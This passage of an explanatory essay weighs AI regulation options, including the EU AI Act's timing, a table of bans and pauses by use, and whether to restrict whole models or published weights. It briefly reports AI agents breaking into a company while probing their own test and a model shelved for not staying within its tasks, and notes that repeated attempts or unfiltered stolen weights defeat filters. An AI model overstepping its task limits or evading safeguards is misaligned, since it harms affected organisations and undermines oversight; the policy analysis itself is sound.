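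This division fits the criteria well. A ban on agencies scoring people by a spouse's nationality is proportionate because nobody loses much by it. Banning all software from benefit decisions would be harder to defend, since officials can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced too. A duty to explain decisions and hear appeals would prevent much of the harm with less loss. The timing is harder to justify, because the same amendment postpones the high-risk duties for systems like these to December 2027, although the Dutch parents' cases had already provided evidence of the harm. The Act also exempts purely military systems, so it does not apply to autonomous weapons.

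### What the same models do well

The models that can break into computers also do useful work. In January 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's mathematical system Aristotle solved a problem attributed to the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns when the product of two factorials divides the product of two others. (The factorial of 4, for example, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the companies about this result.

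A theorem about factorials is evidence that a general-purpose model can contribute to new knowledge, although the theorem won't save any lives by itself and many claims about AI's scientific discoveries are much harder to check. People also use the same models to write software, translate documents and explain medical letters. Anyone who wants to restrict a whole model, rather than ban one use of it, has to count the loss of all this work.

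The criteria therefore support quite different measures for different uses.

| Use | Measure | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that select people as targets | Ban | Nothing, if the argument from dignity is right |
| Detailed help with biological or chemical weapons | Access only for vetted researchers | Good evidence that the model adds nothing to other sources, or defences that make the help harmless |
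| Tests in which AI agents attack computers | Pause | An outside check that the agents can't leave the test |
| Scoring people by irrelevant traits | Ban | Nothing |
| Other automated decisions about work, credit or benefits | Design standards, with reasons and appeals | Nothing while people use the software |

The evidence for restricting automated benefit decisions is better than the evidence about biological weapons, yet the measure in the table is milder because the harm is easier to reverse. Nobody can recall a virus after its release, but officials can usually repay a family and restore its benefits, even if they can't undo everything that years of debt have done to it.

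### When one model can do everything

Separate rules for each use of AI assume that people can separate the uses. Critics reply that a general-purpose model has all its capabilities at once. A company may forbid customers to use a model for cyber attacks, but the model still has the capability, so every copy is still dangerous. On this view, a government should restrict the whole model once any of its capabilities becomes dangerous enough.

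Filters only partly solve the problem. If a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A company can notice repeated attempts and close the account, but only while the model runs on the company's own computers. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), or if someone steals them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the filter.

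The committee veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose for military AI has the same difficulty. The veto would not restrict publication, so an army could download a published model and the committee could not stop it. Sahoo and colleagues also suggest licences that forbid using a system for surveillance, which would bind an honest company but probably not a hostile government.

Use-by-use rules also fail when a model does something that nobody chose. A rule against cyber attacks restricts customers, but it does not stop agents that break into a company while trying to understand their own test. The danger then comes from the model's general behaviour, so the restriction has to cover the model until its developer has corrected that behaviour. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it dropped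 the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

Restricting a whole model is still the wrong starting point. It would stop a hospital from using the model for translation in order to stop a burglar from misusing it, and most models can't do anything dangerous enough to justify that. Governments allow the sale of chlorine for a similar reason. A model is easier to control than chlorine in one way, because a company that runs it on its own computers can see every request and withdraw access within minutes, while a chemical firm can't take back a cylinder it has sold.

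Restricting particular uses makes more sense than restricting the whole model as long as the developer keeps control of every copy and the model reliably stays within the tasks people give it. If either condition fails, a rule about uses no longer limits the danger, and the restriction should extend to the whole model. The developer could do this without destroying the model, for example by delaying its release, keeping the weights private, or removing its access to the internet.

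The first condition needs particular care because a company can't take back published weights after thousands of strangers have copied them. Withholding the weights also has drawbacks, since universities and small firms rely on published models, and outside researchers find faults in them that the developer missed. These are good reasons to publish a model with no dangerous capability. But a developer that is unsure whether its model could help a well-funded team make a biological weapon should keep the weights private and give outside researchers supervised access.
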